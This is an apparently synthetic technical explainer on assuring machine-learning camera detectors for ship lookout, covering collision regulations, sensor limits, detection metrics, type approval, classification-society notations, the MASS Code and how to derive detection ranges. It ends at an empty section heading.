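# Assuring machine-learning perception for ship situational awareness

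## What a ship's lookout must detect, and with which sensors

Situational awareness at sea means knowing what is around a ship, how it is moving and where it will be in a few minutes. On most ships, a crew member builds that picture by watching from the bridge, with help from radar and radio. Manufacturers now offer systems that do some of the watching with cameras and a learned detector, which is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained on labelled images to find vessels, people and floating objects in new ones. Assurance means gathering evidence that the detector finds what it should, early enough and in stated conditions, so that a shipowner, surveyor or government can rely on it. That work starts with the lookout's job, which the detector assists with or takes over.

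### The lookout duty

"Lookout" means both the duty and the person who does it. Two sets of international rules define it, both from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Rule 5 of the collision regulations, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not list the objects to detect or set a detection distance or a tolerable error rate. Courts and accident investigators judge afterwards whether a particular watch was proper.

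The STCW convention governs the training and duties of seafarers. Its watchkeeping code, reproduced in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), requires the lookout to appraise the risk of collision and stranding and to detect ships and aircraft in distress, shipwrecked persons, wrecks and debris. A detector that finds only ships therefore covers part of this duty, and the easier part, because a swimmer shows little more than a head above the water.

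The code also restricts who may keep the lookout. The lookout must be able to give the duty full attention and may not take on any task that interferes with it. The person steering does not count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel. The officer of the watch may be the only lookout in daylight, but only after assessing weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and only if help can come to the bridge immediately. The crew may never leave the bridge unattended. The lookout must also listen, because ships in fog make sound signals that a camera cannot detect.

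### Radar, AIS and electronic charts

Radar sends out a short pulse of radio energy and times the echo. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the target's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. *Radar Navigation*, a chapter of the American navigation manual Bowditch, warns that the bearing is much less accurate than the distance and that the echoes of neighbouring targets can merge into one. It gives the radar horizon in nautical miles as 1.22 times the square root of the antenna's height in feet, or about 8.6 nautical miles for an antenna 15 metres up. A tall ship returns an echo from farther away because it rises above that horizon.

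A small boat's weak echo limits radar detection to ranges well inside the horizon. Wood also reflects radio waves more weakly than metal. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) sets minimum detection ranges of 11 miles for a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) and 3.4 miles for a ten-metre boat without a radar reflector. Both figures are for the shorter of the two marine wavelengths and assume no clutter (unwanted echoes from waves or rain). Clutter is usually strongest close to the ship, so by the time a small boat is near enough to return a usable echo, echoes from waves may hide it. According to the Bowditch chapter, a well-tuned short-wavelength radar can detect a drinks can in a flat calm but miss a yacht in a seaway. Rule 6 of the collision regulations requires ships with radar to take into account that small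 vessels, ice and other floating objects may not be detected at an adequate range, and Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty radar information.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed and receives the same data from other ships, typically out to about 20 miles between large ships. It measures nothing outside the ship that carries it. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024), which apply to equipment installed from 2029, a ship at anchor reports every three minutes and a fast ship changing course every two seconds. A ship on a steady course at 12 knots reports every 12 seconds and travels about 74 metres between reports.

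IMO's *AIS transponders* lists the ships that must carry AIS: all ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The Government of Canada's *Section 3. Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* notes that the international rule does not cover pleasure craft, fishing vessels or warships. *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, from the British yachting association RYA, also lists small commercial vessels as exempt. The European Union, however, requires fishing vessels longer than 15 metres to carry AIS and keep it on, according to the European Parliament.

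The main limitation of AIS is that it shows only what transmits, so it misses most small boats, almost anyone in the water, and all ordinary debris. The Canadian guidance warns officers that small craft may be near even when the display shows none, and that masters may at times switch off a compulsory transponder. A receiver also cannot independently check whether a reported position is false. The 2024 standard requires a mechanism that detects disabling and prevents unauthorised changes to the data, but ships will carry older sets for many years.

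Electronic charts hold surveyed depths, coastlines, buoys and known wrecks, and the display uses satellite positioning to show where the ship is among them. The charts cover the whole route, so range hardly matters. They omit anything that moves and anything that has appeared or drifted since the last correction. An error in the ship's position makes it appear in the wrong place relative to everything on the chart, so the watchkeeping code has officers check the position at intervals by an independent method.

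### Cameras and lidar

A daylight camera records light from each direction as a grid of pixels. It gives shape, colour and an accurate bearing, but no direct measure of distance. Bearing alone is useful because, under Rule 7, a collision risk exists whenever the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. Detection range depends on the lens and the resolution. If a camera spreads 3,840 pixels over a 60-degree view, or 64 pixels per degree, a ten-metre boat seen side-on at one nautical mile spans about 20 pixels, and a swimmer's head at 500 metres spans about two. Cameras can therefore usually detect a ship at several miles and a person at a few hundred metres. Darkness is their main limitation, and glare, fog and salt on the lens also degrade the image.

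A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works at night, and a warm head stands out against cold water. It has far fewer pixels than a visible-light camera. With 640 pixels across the same 60 degrees, the ten-metre boat at one mile spans about three, so operators often choose a narrower view to detect objects farther away. The camera misses objects at the same temperature as the sea, such as a waterlogged tree trunk or a container that has drifted for days. Thick fog absorbs the radiation, and the image does not show the colours of navigation lights, which a watchkeeper uses at night to work out which way a vessel is heading.

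Lidar works like radar but uses laser light. It times the return of short pulses and builds a cloud of points, each with a distance accurate to a few centimetres. Its range is usually from tens of metres to a few hundred, which suits berthing and harbour work. At 12 knots a ship covers 300 metres in under 50 seconds, too little time for a large ship to do much to avoid an obstacle. Spray and fog scatter the pulses, and smooth water reflects them away from the sensor.

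### How a learned detector works

A learned detector is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, people draw a box round every object of interest in thousands of images and name each object. An optimisation procedure then changes the numbers step by step until the network's boxes agree with the drawn ones. On board, the network takes in a new camera frame and returns a list. Each entry has a box (four numbers for its place and size in the image), a class such as "sailing boat" or "buoy", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network tends to propose several overlapping boxes for one object, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and discards its near-duplicates. The software then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold set by the developer.

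The detector's score for a box is usually not a probability, though it looks like one. Someone must check and adjust the scores against images like those the ship will meet before a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten boxes with that score are correct.

*Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes a month of trials with a camera at the Harmaja pilot station in Finland. The video was run through a detector from the widely used YOLO family, using both a ready-made network and one trained specially on vessels. The report's requirements cover only the detection phase, in which the system establishes that something other than water is present. A network trained only on vessels does not meet even this requirement when the object is a floating log.

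### Thresholds and metrics

Raising the detector's confidence threshold removes false boxes around wave crests and reflections, but it also makes the detector miss some real boats and other faint objects. To measure this trade-off, a tester needs a rule for when a box is correct. The usual rule accepts a box if its class matches and its intersection over union with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

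Suppose a set of test images contains 1,000 boats. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector draws 900 boxes, 810 of them on boats, for a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81. At 0.2, it draws 1,500 boxes, 930 of them on boats, so precision falls to 0.62 and recall rises to 0.93. Varying the threshold over its whole range traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under the curve is the average precision for that class. Mean average precision, which developers quote most often, is the mean over all classes. One common variant also averages over stricter thresholds for the overlap between predicted and true boxes, up to 0.95.

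These metrics suit the comparison of one network with another. For a lookout they have several faults:

- Mean average precision sums up all thresholds, while a ship runs with one.
- The overlap rule punishes small errors on distant objects. If a box four pixels square sits one pixel too far right and one too low, the ratio is 0.39, and the tester counts a miss and a false detection although the bearing was good enough for any watchkeeper.
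- Precision depends on how many real objects the test images contain. A detector with a fixed rate of false boxes has high precision in a crowded harbour and very low precision on an empty ocean.

Counting by image also hides whether a detector's misses are spread across all boats or concentrated on one. If ten boats each appear in 100 frames, a detector that misses every boat in a tenth of its frames has a recall of 0.9, and so does one that finds nine boats in every frame and never finds the tenth. Only the second leaves the ship heading for a boat that nobody has reported. A better unit for assurance is the encounter, meaning one approach of one target from first possible sighting to passing. The miss rate is then the share of real targets that the system has not detected by the required range, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per hour of operation. Jokela and Kauvo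 ask for at least 25 frames per second, or 90,000 an hour, so one false box in every thousand frames would produce 90 alarms an hour if the system passed each one on.

### Three uses of a detector

The harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on how the detector's output is used. In the least demanding use, the detector alerts a watchkeeper while the crew keeps the lookout exactly as before, and it is one more of Rule 5's available means. A miss then leaves the ship no worse off than it would have been without the system, as long as the watchkeeper has not come to rely on it. False alarms do more harm in this use, because people mute a device that keeps interrupting them.

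A detector may also replace the lookout under limited conditions. Jokela and Kauvo envisage this for a bridge that has fewer people, or none, for certain periods. They limit it to open sea, wind up to Beaufort 3 (a gentle breeze), visible-light cameras only, and more than 400 lux, roughly the light at sunrise or sunset. The watchkeeping code already permits one officer to watch alone in suitable daylight, so by day the system would mostly replace a lookout the ship can already do without. At night, when the code does not let the officer watch alone, there is too little light for the cameras. To save labour by day, the system would have to replace the officer too, which the rule against an unattended bridge forbids. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Lookouts* (2013) explicitly assigns the lookout function to a member of the navigational watch.

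The most demanding use is to feed an autonomous navigation system, which decides on course and speed. Such a system needs more than boxes in an image. It needs tracks, which are estimates of each object's position and motion, updated as new detections arrive and usually based on several sensors. No person checks the system's decisions before it acts, so a false alarm can cause an unnecessary turn and a miss can cause a collision. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which governments may apply from 1 July 2026, treats situational awareness as a function that can be autonomous separately from other functions, even with a crew aboard. Under the Code, the system should continuously monitor and analyse all information necessary for safe navigation and predict what comes next, but the Code sets no required range or miss rate. Compliance with the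 collision regulations remains compulsory, and people still keep a watch, on board or ashore.

The boundary between an alerting aid and an autonomous function is less clear than it looks. The MASS Code defines "control action" to include acquiring and analysing information, and its preamble mentions technology that augments the crew's functions as well as technology that replaces them. In practice, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) decides whether a system falls under the Code, which applies only where that state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

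### Who approves what

The maker specifies the detector, tests it and writes the documents. A classification society, such as DNV, Bureau Veritas or ClassNK, sets technical rules for ships and their equipment, checks the maker's evidence and surveys the ship. The flag state has legal authority over the ship's safety and often delegates surveys and certificates to a classification society. Under IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), part of the main treaty on safety at sea, the flag state decides which of the equipment rules do not apply to fishing vessels and to ships below 150 gross tonnage.

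Under the MASS Code, the applicant for approval of an autonomous cargo ship agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state, and the benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, then issues a certificate for the whole ship. A detector is verified and validated only as one of the ship's systems. The Code is voluntary and does not cover passenger ships. After approval, IMO lists software updates that may affect a system's stability among the changes that can require an additional survey, and retraining a network could well count as such an update.

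## What type approval tests and why learned detectors fit it badly

Most equipment on a ship's bridge is type-approved. An approval body tests a specimen of a design against a published standard and issues a certificate, and surveyors then accept every unit built to that design without repeating the tests. This works when a standard can describe what the device must do and when later units behave like the specimen. Marine radar meets both conditions fairly well, so its approval shows what the process normally involves.

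### A radar's route to approval

In the European Union, type approval falls under the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU), which covers equipment on ships that fly a member state's flag. The current equipment list is an annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1533*, in force since September 2025. Each entry gives the treaty rules and IMO resolutions the item must satisfy, the testing standards, and the assessment procedures, or modules, that the maker may choose from. Under module B, an independent body designated by a member state examines the design and a specimen. For production, the body either audits the maker's production quality system (module D), audits its final inspection and testing (module E), or checks the finished products (module F).

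An item without an entry on the list cannot use this route. The list follows international instruments. No SOLAS rule requires a ship to carry a camera-based lookout system, and IMO has set no performance standard for one, so the list has no entry for these systems. If the Commission adds one, makers who already hold a national approval would probably get time to adapt. For items added in 2025, the transition runs until September 2028.

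The general tests for a radar come from IEC 60945, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2002), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The tester runs the radar in dry heat, damp heat and cold, shakes it, and exposes it to salt mist. Any parts that stand in the open are also exposed to rain and spray. The tester varies and interrupts the power supply, measures the radio noise the radar gives off, and subjects it to radio fields, voltage surges and electrostatic discharge. The tester also checks how far the radar must be from a magnetic compass and whether anyone could touch a dangerous voltage.

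During these tests the tester checks that the equipment still operates, or measures selected parameters against the limits in the product's own standard. A camera-based lookout system can undergo the same tests, because its housing and computer face the same heat, salt and vibration as a radar's. To check its operation, the tester can play the same recording through the detector before, during and after heating and compare the results. This comparison will show whether a hot processor slows down and drops frames, but not whether the detector finds boats.

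### Radar performance tests

The performance requirements for radar are in resolution MSC.192(79), an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its seventy-ninth session* (2004). IEC 62388, the product standard for shipborne radar, gives the test methods and required results. The resolution sets minimum detection ranges for conditions without clutter and an antenna 15 metres above the sea. At those ranges, the radar must show the target in at least 8 of 10 scans, with a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand.

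The resolution describes a small target by its height above the water and its radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strong an echo it returns. These are the values for the shorter of the two marine wavelengths, with the ranges for both:

| Target | Height (m) | Cross-section (m²) | Range, short wavelength (nautical miles) | Range, long wavelength (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
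| Small vessel with a standard radar reflector | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Buoy with a corner reflector | 3.5 | 10 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Typical buoy | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Ten-metre boat without a reflector | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The two numbers make the requirement easy to test. A metal reflector with a known cross-section, mounted at a known height, can stand in for a boat, and a test house in another country can repeat the measurement. But the test leaves out the clutter that often hides small boats.

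The rule of 8 scans in 10 does not transfer directly to video. A radar antenna that turns 24 times a minute takes 25 seconds to make ten scans, and in that time the target rises and falls on several waves. A camera running at 25 frames per second takes ten frames in 0.4 seconds. Those frames are nearly identical, so a detector that finds the target in one will usually find it in the others.

### What a certificate attests

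DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* (2024) for two Kongsberg Maritime systems shows what a maker receives when a product is approved. K-Chief controls and monitors machinery, cargo and ballast, and K-Safe handles emergency shutdown and detects fire and gas. Neither is a lookout sensor, but the form of the approval is typical. DNV certifies that both comply with its ship rules, including a section on cyber security, and accepts them for installation on all vessels it classes.

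The approval covers a list of components and basic software release 8.12. DNV gives each component a class for temperature, humidity, vibration, electromagnetic compatibility and enclosure, and gives many of them a safe distance from the compass. The supporting test reports date from 1998 to 2022, so hardware evidence can support an approval for decades if the design does not change.

Checks continue after the certificate is issued. For each delivery, Kongsberg must submit documents for the particular ship, including an analysis of what happens when a part fails, and the system must pass a factory test before it is shipped to the yard. Kongsberg must record every software change for as long as the system is in use. DNV must evaluate and approve major changes before they are installed on board, and a change that affects a function covered by the rules may require a new functional test. The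 approval covers minor changes without further review. At renewal, DNV inspects random samples from the production line, where practicable, and checks that software versions still match the approved documents. This certificate ran for two years, until 27 June 2026, but its expiry date does not apply to equipment already installed.

### Night-vision equipment as a precedent

High-speed craft carry night-vision equipment, which is closer to a camera-based lookout than radar is. ISO 16273, *Ships and marine technology* (2020), builds on an IMO resolution and sets a test for this equipment. The equipment must detect a black metal target at 600 metres or more with a probability of at least 90%, under starlight with no moon or cloud. The part of the target above the water is 1.5 metres long and 0.5 metres high, and represents hazards such as unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers and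 whales. The target must have been in the sea for at least 24 hours, which brings it close to the water's temperature and makes it harder for a thermal camera to detect. A craft at 35 knots covers 600 metres in about 33 seconds.

The standard combines laboratory tests with sea trials. For thermal cameras, the laboratory tests include measuring the smallest temperature difference an observer can see on the display. Notes from the standard's drafting group, published by the Nippon Foundation, show that in 1999 its members wanted to do as much testing as possible in laboratories and considered reproducible tests necessary for worldwide acceptance.

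However, a person does the detecting, by looking at a picture that the equipment shows in real time. Image processing is allowed only on demand, as a temporary aid, with a permanent indication that it is running. The navigator must be able to bring back the unaltered image with one action of one hand. That image may have its brightness and contrast adjusted, but it may not undergo any processing that takes neighbouring pixels into account. A neural network combines neighbouring pixels, so its output could not replace this picture. A maker could draw the network's detection boxes over the image as additional information, provided they hid nothing essential, but passing the standard's tests would be evidence only about the picture underneath.

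The target is also very small for a network. In ISO's example, one pixel covers 0.83 milliradians, which is half a metre at 600 metres, so the target would be three pixels wide and one pixel high. A navigator may notice a speck that stays in place while the waves around it move, but a detector that examines single frames would have almost nothing to recognise. A 600-metre requirement would therefore call for a longer lens or a sensor with more pixels, and the field of view must still be at least 20 degrees wide.

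ISO 16273 is therefore a useful model for testing the camera and designing a sea trial, but not for testing the network. Its revision will probably not change this. Work on the revision began on 3 December 2025, and its title still refers to night-vision equipment for high-speed craft, according to *Ships and marine technology*, the project record from the German standards body DIN. The closest other ISO draft, in the smart-shipping part of ISO's *Ships and marine technology*, gives a method for inspecting radar blind areas, and its abstract does not mention cameras.

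### Why the method breaks down

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime* (2026), a draft proposal to IMO, argues that a machine-learning system can be highly reliable in the situations it was trained on and then fail in unusual ones, such as extreme weather, a degraded sensor or a new type of vessel. Approval bodies have no objective standard for such equipment, so they must either decline requests or approve on differing criteria. The Commission wrote the paper to persuade IMO to act, and it names no application that a body has refused. The technical difficulty is still real, and it has several causes.

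A standard needs a target that any test house can reproduce. IMO could specify one in a few lines for water-level detectors in cargo holds. The alarm must sound within 100 millimetres of the set level, and the sensor must work through ten immersions in seawater thick with ore dust, coal dust or grain, without having its filters cleaned. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a boat, which may be a kayak, a trawler or a half-sunk dinghy, in any colour and seen from any side. The network learns what a boat is only from its training images. A network trained on boats might therefore miss ISO's black metal target, and one trained on such targets could pass the test and still miss kayaks. Testers can instead agree on a list of real craft, with sizes, viewing angles and ranges. They can keep the metal target for testing the camera, along with ISO's checks on field of view, lens cleaning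 and image steadiness.

Laboratory tests also cover few scenes. A heat chamber needs only a few temperatures, because a unit that works at both extremes will almost certainly work between them. Success on two scenes doesn't show that a detector will work on the scenes between them. It may find a white boat in a flat calm and in a rough sea, but miss it in a moderate sea with the sun low behind it. Six kinds of light, five sea states, four levels of visibility, ten types of craft, eight viewing angles and five ranges make 48,000 combinations, even with the same coastline behind the boat. Testers can play thousands of recorded encounters through the detector in a laboratory, identically each time, as ISO's drafting group wanted. But they must choose recordings that represent the ship's waters and keep them from the maker, who could otherwise train on them.

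Wear and manufacturing faults affect units separately, and approval bodies have good methods for handling them. They inspect random samples, and safety systems such as K-Safe can have two channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown. If each channel fails independently 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But two copies of one network miss the same boats, so if one copy misses 1% of targets, the pair misses 1% too. Sampling the production line doesn't help either, because every copy has the same weakness. A second camera still protects against a broken camera, and the usual tests of power loss and component failure still apply. For the network itself, testers can collect every known miss and run it again on each new version. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, will often fail on different targets.

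A detector's performance also depends on the ship. IMO's radar ranges assume an antenna at 15 metres, and an installer can calculate the effect of another height from the geometry, but no formula does this for a learned detector. From a camera three metres above the water, the top of a four-metre boat stands out against the sky. From a bridge 30 metres up, the whole boat appears against waves and at a steeper angle, and a network trained on images from small craft may have had no examples of that view. Local boats and coastlines differ too. The approval body can state the tested mounting heights and sea areas on the certificate and require a short trial on each ship. This trial could be added to the factory test and ship-specific documents that DNV already requires for each delivery.

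After retraining, a detector is no longer the product that was certified. DNV's distinction between major and minor changes works for ordinary software because an engineer can usually tell which functions a change affects. Retraining a network with a few hundred extra images can alter every weight, and inspecting the weights does not show how its behaviour has changed. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 40. The new version misses fewer overall, but 25 of its misses could be boats that the old version found. The maker can fix the network's weights at approval, give each retrained version its own number and run the full set of recordings again. The tester should then compare the versions encounter by encounter. DNV's existing rules on documenting changes and checking versions can stay as they are.

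A narrow test leaves more of the risk unexamined for a learned detector than for radar. Radar has some of these problems too. Modern sets use software to suppress clutter and follow targets, makers update that software, and the sets' certificates also rest on a few targets in calm conditions. But the physics of radar explains most of its misses, and navigators know what to expect, so they can slow down or post another lookout. Neither the maker nor the crew can yet predict with the same confidence which boat a learned detector will miss.

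### Attempts to write a standard

No standard for camera-based lookout appears to be close. In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considered a paper from Austria and other states on the urgent need for performance standards for AI in marine equipment. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records one view that a formal proposal at the next meeting would be premature, and another that the scope should extend to AI used by companies ashore. The committee did not start work on a standard, but it invited a proposal at a future session for a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment. Its next session is due from 14 to 18 December 2026.

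The EU's draft had planned for a finished recommendation in 2028, after two sessions of the responsible sub-committee, but that timetable depended on approval in May. The recommendation would cover risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. It would apply only to AI built into bridge and radio equipment that SOLAS requires, such as a radar that classifies objects. A separate camera system that a shipowner buys voluntarily might fall outside it, although the committee's phrase "safety-critical equipment" could be interpreted more broadly. The European Commission also argues that IMO's code for autonomous ships will not fill the gap.

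The EU's AI Act affects marine equipment indirectly. It classifies an AI system as high-risk when the system is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws, including the Marine Equipment Directive. However, Article 2(2) exempts those products from most of the Act. One of the provisions that still applies is Article 105, which requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and test standards under the Directive. A radar maker therefore has to meet those requirements only once they appear in a marine standard, and no such standard exists yet. Article 105 does not cover a separate camera system that is not on the Directive's list. The Commission described the law this way in July 2026, citing the Act as published in 2024 and mentioning no amendment to these articles.

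### What classification societies issue instead

Without a common standard, each classification society uses its own forms of guidance and approval. DNV publishes recommended practices, which are voluntary guidance for arguing that a particular system is safe. Others have issued notations, which are additions to a ship's class certificate, or approvals of a single design or project. The names of these notations and approvals can suggest that they cover more than they do.

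Bureau Veritas' *Ships Equipped with Smart Systems* (2026), rule note NR675, took effect in July 2026 and offers a notation for smart navigation, SMART(Nx), where x is a number from 1 to 3 for the system's level of connection to shore. A ship can qualify by holding either the society's notation for dynamic positioning, in which thrusters keep the ship on station, or its notation for integrated bridges, along with an integrated navigation system that meets IMO's standard. Neither option requires a camera or a test of object detection, and the rule note excludes systems that enable autonomous or remote operation.

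NR675 also has a notation for special functions that its other sections do not cover, which might suit a camera-based alerting aid. Bureau Veritas grants it case by case, and only for systems in its lowest risk category, whose loss must not endanger people, the ship or the environment. The surveyor checks that the system produces its outputs and reports on data availability and sensor calibration. The rules for this notation set no detection range or miss rate. A system that replaces part of the lookout could hardly qualify, because its loss would leave part of the sea unwatched.

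Lloyd's Register's NAV1 notation requires an unobstructed view all round from the bridge, which limits cargo because high stacks of containers block the view. Splash247's *LR approves camera-based solution to boost boxship cargo capacity* reports that Lloyd's Register gave the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Samho approval in principle for a container ship design that uses remote cameras to restore the view. The assessment covered the system's design, risks and configuration. A person looks at a screen to see what the containers hide, so the system does not need software that recognises boats.

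Approval in principle is generally an early opinion on a design. Marine Link describes one that Bureau Veritas gave to GAMA, Greenroom's autonomous navigation software, which combines data from several sensors. Bureau Veritas assessed the design within a defined scope and confirmed that its overall principles agree with the society's rules for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The assessment does not establish how often the finished system misses a target.

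ClassNK's technology qualification of Orca AI's perception system is the closest any society has come to approving a learned detector for lookout work. The Maritime Executive's *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026) is Orca AI's own press release. The qualification covers the system as used in DFFAS+, a Japanese project of 51 companies to bring fully autonomous ships into commercial service. Three units with colour and thermal cameras give a view all round the ship and send tracks to the autonomous navigation system, which is the most demanding use of a detector. Orca AI says the qualification confirms that its perception meets the performance requirements for autonomous navigation, and describes it as part of a system for Japanese waters.

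The project's main ship, the *Genbu*, also holds an automatic-navigation notation from ClassNK and an autonomous-vessel certificate from Japan's transport ministry. The qualification is separate from these and covers the perception system within the project. The press release gives no detection range, miss rate, sea state or visibility limit. An owner fitting the same cameras at a different height on another ship in other waters would need those figures from ClassNK or Orca AI before relying on the qualification.

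## Setting detection ranges and operating limits

The MASS Code sets no detection range or miss rate. Paragraph 16.4.2 requires only that an autonomous navigation system maintain "adequate situational awareness". Whoever applies for approval (the "submitter", in the Code's terms) therefore has to work out the figures from the Code's functional requirements and a risk assessment, and agree them with the flag state early in IMO's approval process. By the end of the preliminary design, the design should be clear enough for both sides to settle performance criteria that tests can verify. The limits that the flag state accepts then go into a record attached to the ship's certificate.

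Two flag states may accept different figures for the same cameras, and that will probably continue for some years. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group is due to start planning a trial phase for the voluntary Code in December 2026, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032. The timetable does not commit IMO to setting detection ranges.

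### Operating limits at two levels

A detection range is of little use without the conditions in which it holds. The Code describes those conditions for the whole ship in the operational envelope, which sets out the ship's capabilities and limitations. For each system, it describes them in the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which that system can work as intended. These include weather and geography, and also internal events such as a failed component. The envelope includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems, but its limits need not match theirs.

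A ship's cameras might need five nautical miles of visibility, while its envelope allows fog as long as the radar works, the speed stays below 8 knots and a second person joins the watch. When fog comes down, the cameras leave their ODD, but the ship is still inside its envelope, so the Code treats this as a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer stay within the envelope and must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as stopping in open water and calling the master. The steps into and out of that state must be testable. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state. A deviation beyond the fallback state triggers a contingency plan.

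All of this depends on the detector detecting that it has left its ODD. The Code calls for this ability, but it is hard to achieve. One detection range is also rarely enough. The form for the ship's record calls for different limits for normal and degraded states, so the submitter needs one range for clear weather at full speed and another for fog at 8 knots.

### From closing speed to range

The required range is the closing speed multiplied by the time needed to act. A ship at 15 knots meeting a boat at 10 knots head-on closes at 25 knots. If the ship needs ten minutes to act, the system must report the boat at a range of 25 × 10/60, or about 4.2 nautical miles.

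The ten minutes are a planning figure that the submitter has to justify. For example, the software might take one minute to confirm a target and raise an alert, the officer three to assess the situation and decide, and the ship six to turn and open a safe passing distance. If the officer is elsewhere and needs five more minutes to reach the bridge, the required detection range grows to 6.3 miles. The Code calls for "ample time" for a person who has to take over. Time can also be lost to faults, since a video-surveillance standard cited by Jokela and Kauvo allows a system 100 seconds to report a failed device, during which the ship and boat close by 0.7 miles.

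Speed affects the required detection range just as much. With the same ten minutes, the system must detect a drifting object at 2.5 miles and a 30-knot motorboat at 7.5 miles. If the ship slows to 8 knots, the range for the 10-knot boat drops to 3 miles.

The required detection range also depends on direction. On a collision course the bearing stays constant, so the other vessel must move across the line of sight as fast as the ship does. If the other vessel is 60 degrees off the bow, a ship at 15 knots moves across that line at 13 knots, so no vessel slower than 13 knots can be on a collision course from that bearing or from further aft. A 30-knot boat can be on a collision course from any direction. It closes at 26 knots from directly abeam, which requires a detection range of 4.3 miles, and at 15 knots from astern, which requires 2.5 miles.

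Jokela and Kauvo require a field of view of 120 degrees ahead, the arc a bridge-layout standard specifies for the person at the wheel, and they ignore objects behind the ship. This is enough only for slow traffic. Bolbot, Owen and colleagues (2023) argue for 360 degrees in *Investigation of Statutory and Class society Based Requirements for Electronic Lookout*, because officers walk around the bridge and out to its wings. Most of their 17 requirements, which come from the conventions and class guidelines, describe functions without giving figures.

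### Ranges from radar and from eyesight

Jokela and Kauvo's list of 46 requirements remains the most detailed public attempt to quantify what an electronic lookout must do, though they do not present it as complete. The list started from *Electronic lookout function for increased ship safety*, a paper by Tervo and Lehtovaara, two employees of ABB, a maker of ship automation. Tervo and Lehtovaara point out that there is no quantitative minimum for a human lookout, so there is no figure for a machine to match.

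Jokela and Kauvo based their detection ranges on IMO's radar standard. The camera system must detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage at 11 nautical miles, a 10-metre boat at 3.4 and a 60-metre-high shoreline at 20. These ranges apply straight ahead and fall to three-quarters or half in other directions. The system must detect the target in 80% of video frames, a requirement adapted from the radar rule of 8 scans in 10.

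Some of these ranges don't apply to a camera. The five miles for a small vessel assumes a radar reflector, which barely changes how the boat looks. Others are stricter than a ship needs. Two ships closing at 40 knots still have more than 16 minutes at 11 miles, and both would normally show on radar and AIS. The ten-metre boat may show on neither, and detecting it at 3.4 miles leaves about eight minutes at a closing speed of 25 knots. The list has no range for a person in the water or for debris.

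The 80% figure is also hard to apply. The system must detect "each object of interest 80 % of the time". Read literally, this means no boat may go unseen, and no test can prove that none will. If a tester reads it as an average over boats, one in five may go unseen, or 200 a year on a ship with 1,000 encounters a year. Counting frames doesn't help much either, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The list also sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that reported objects all over an empty sea could pass.

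The operating limits also have gaps. A calm, foggy noon on the open sea meets the list's limits on area, wind and light. Jokela and Kauvo restrict their report to clear weather, but the list sets no minimum visibility in miles, and a 20-mile range needs visibility of well over 20 miles. Wind is also an imperfect measure of waves, because swell from a distant storm can be high in a light breeze. The Code's examples of ODD limits include wave height.

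Lehtovaara and Tervo (2021), in *Maritime Digitalization*, base the detection range on human eyesight instead. A deck officer with the minimum permitted eyesight can resolve about 2 arcminutes, a thirtieth of a degree. They argue that a camera system does as well as a lookout if, in good visibility, it detects any object whose smaller visible dimension spans that angle, whether the object is above the horizon or in front of it. In reduced visibility, the system must detect any object of that angular size out to the limit of visibility. By this standard, it needs to detect a ten-metre boat standing two metres above the water at only 1.9 miles, a little over half the radar figure.

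The eyesight rule is useful because it applies to any object, including those with no available radar figure. But it sets a lenient standard for the machine because it leaves out binoculars. An eye test also measures whether a person can make out detail, not whether a tired person notices a boat. According to Marine Link, Tervo considers humans and automation too different for "equivalent or better" performance to be a meaningful requirement for a single function. Even so, a submitter needs some number for human performance, and 2 arcminutes at least has a stated origin.

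### The Harmaja tests

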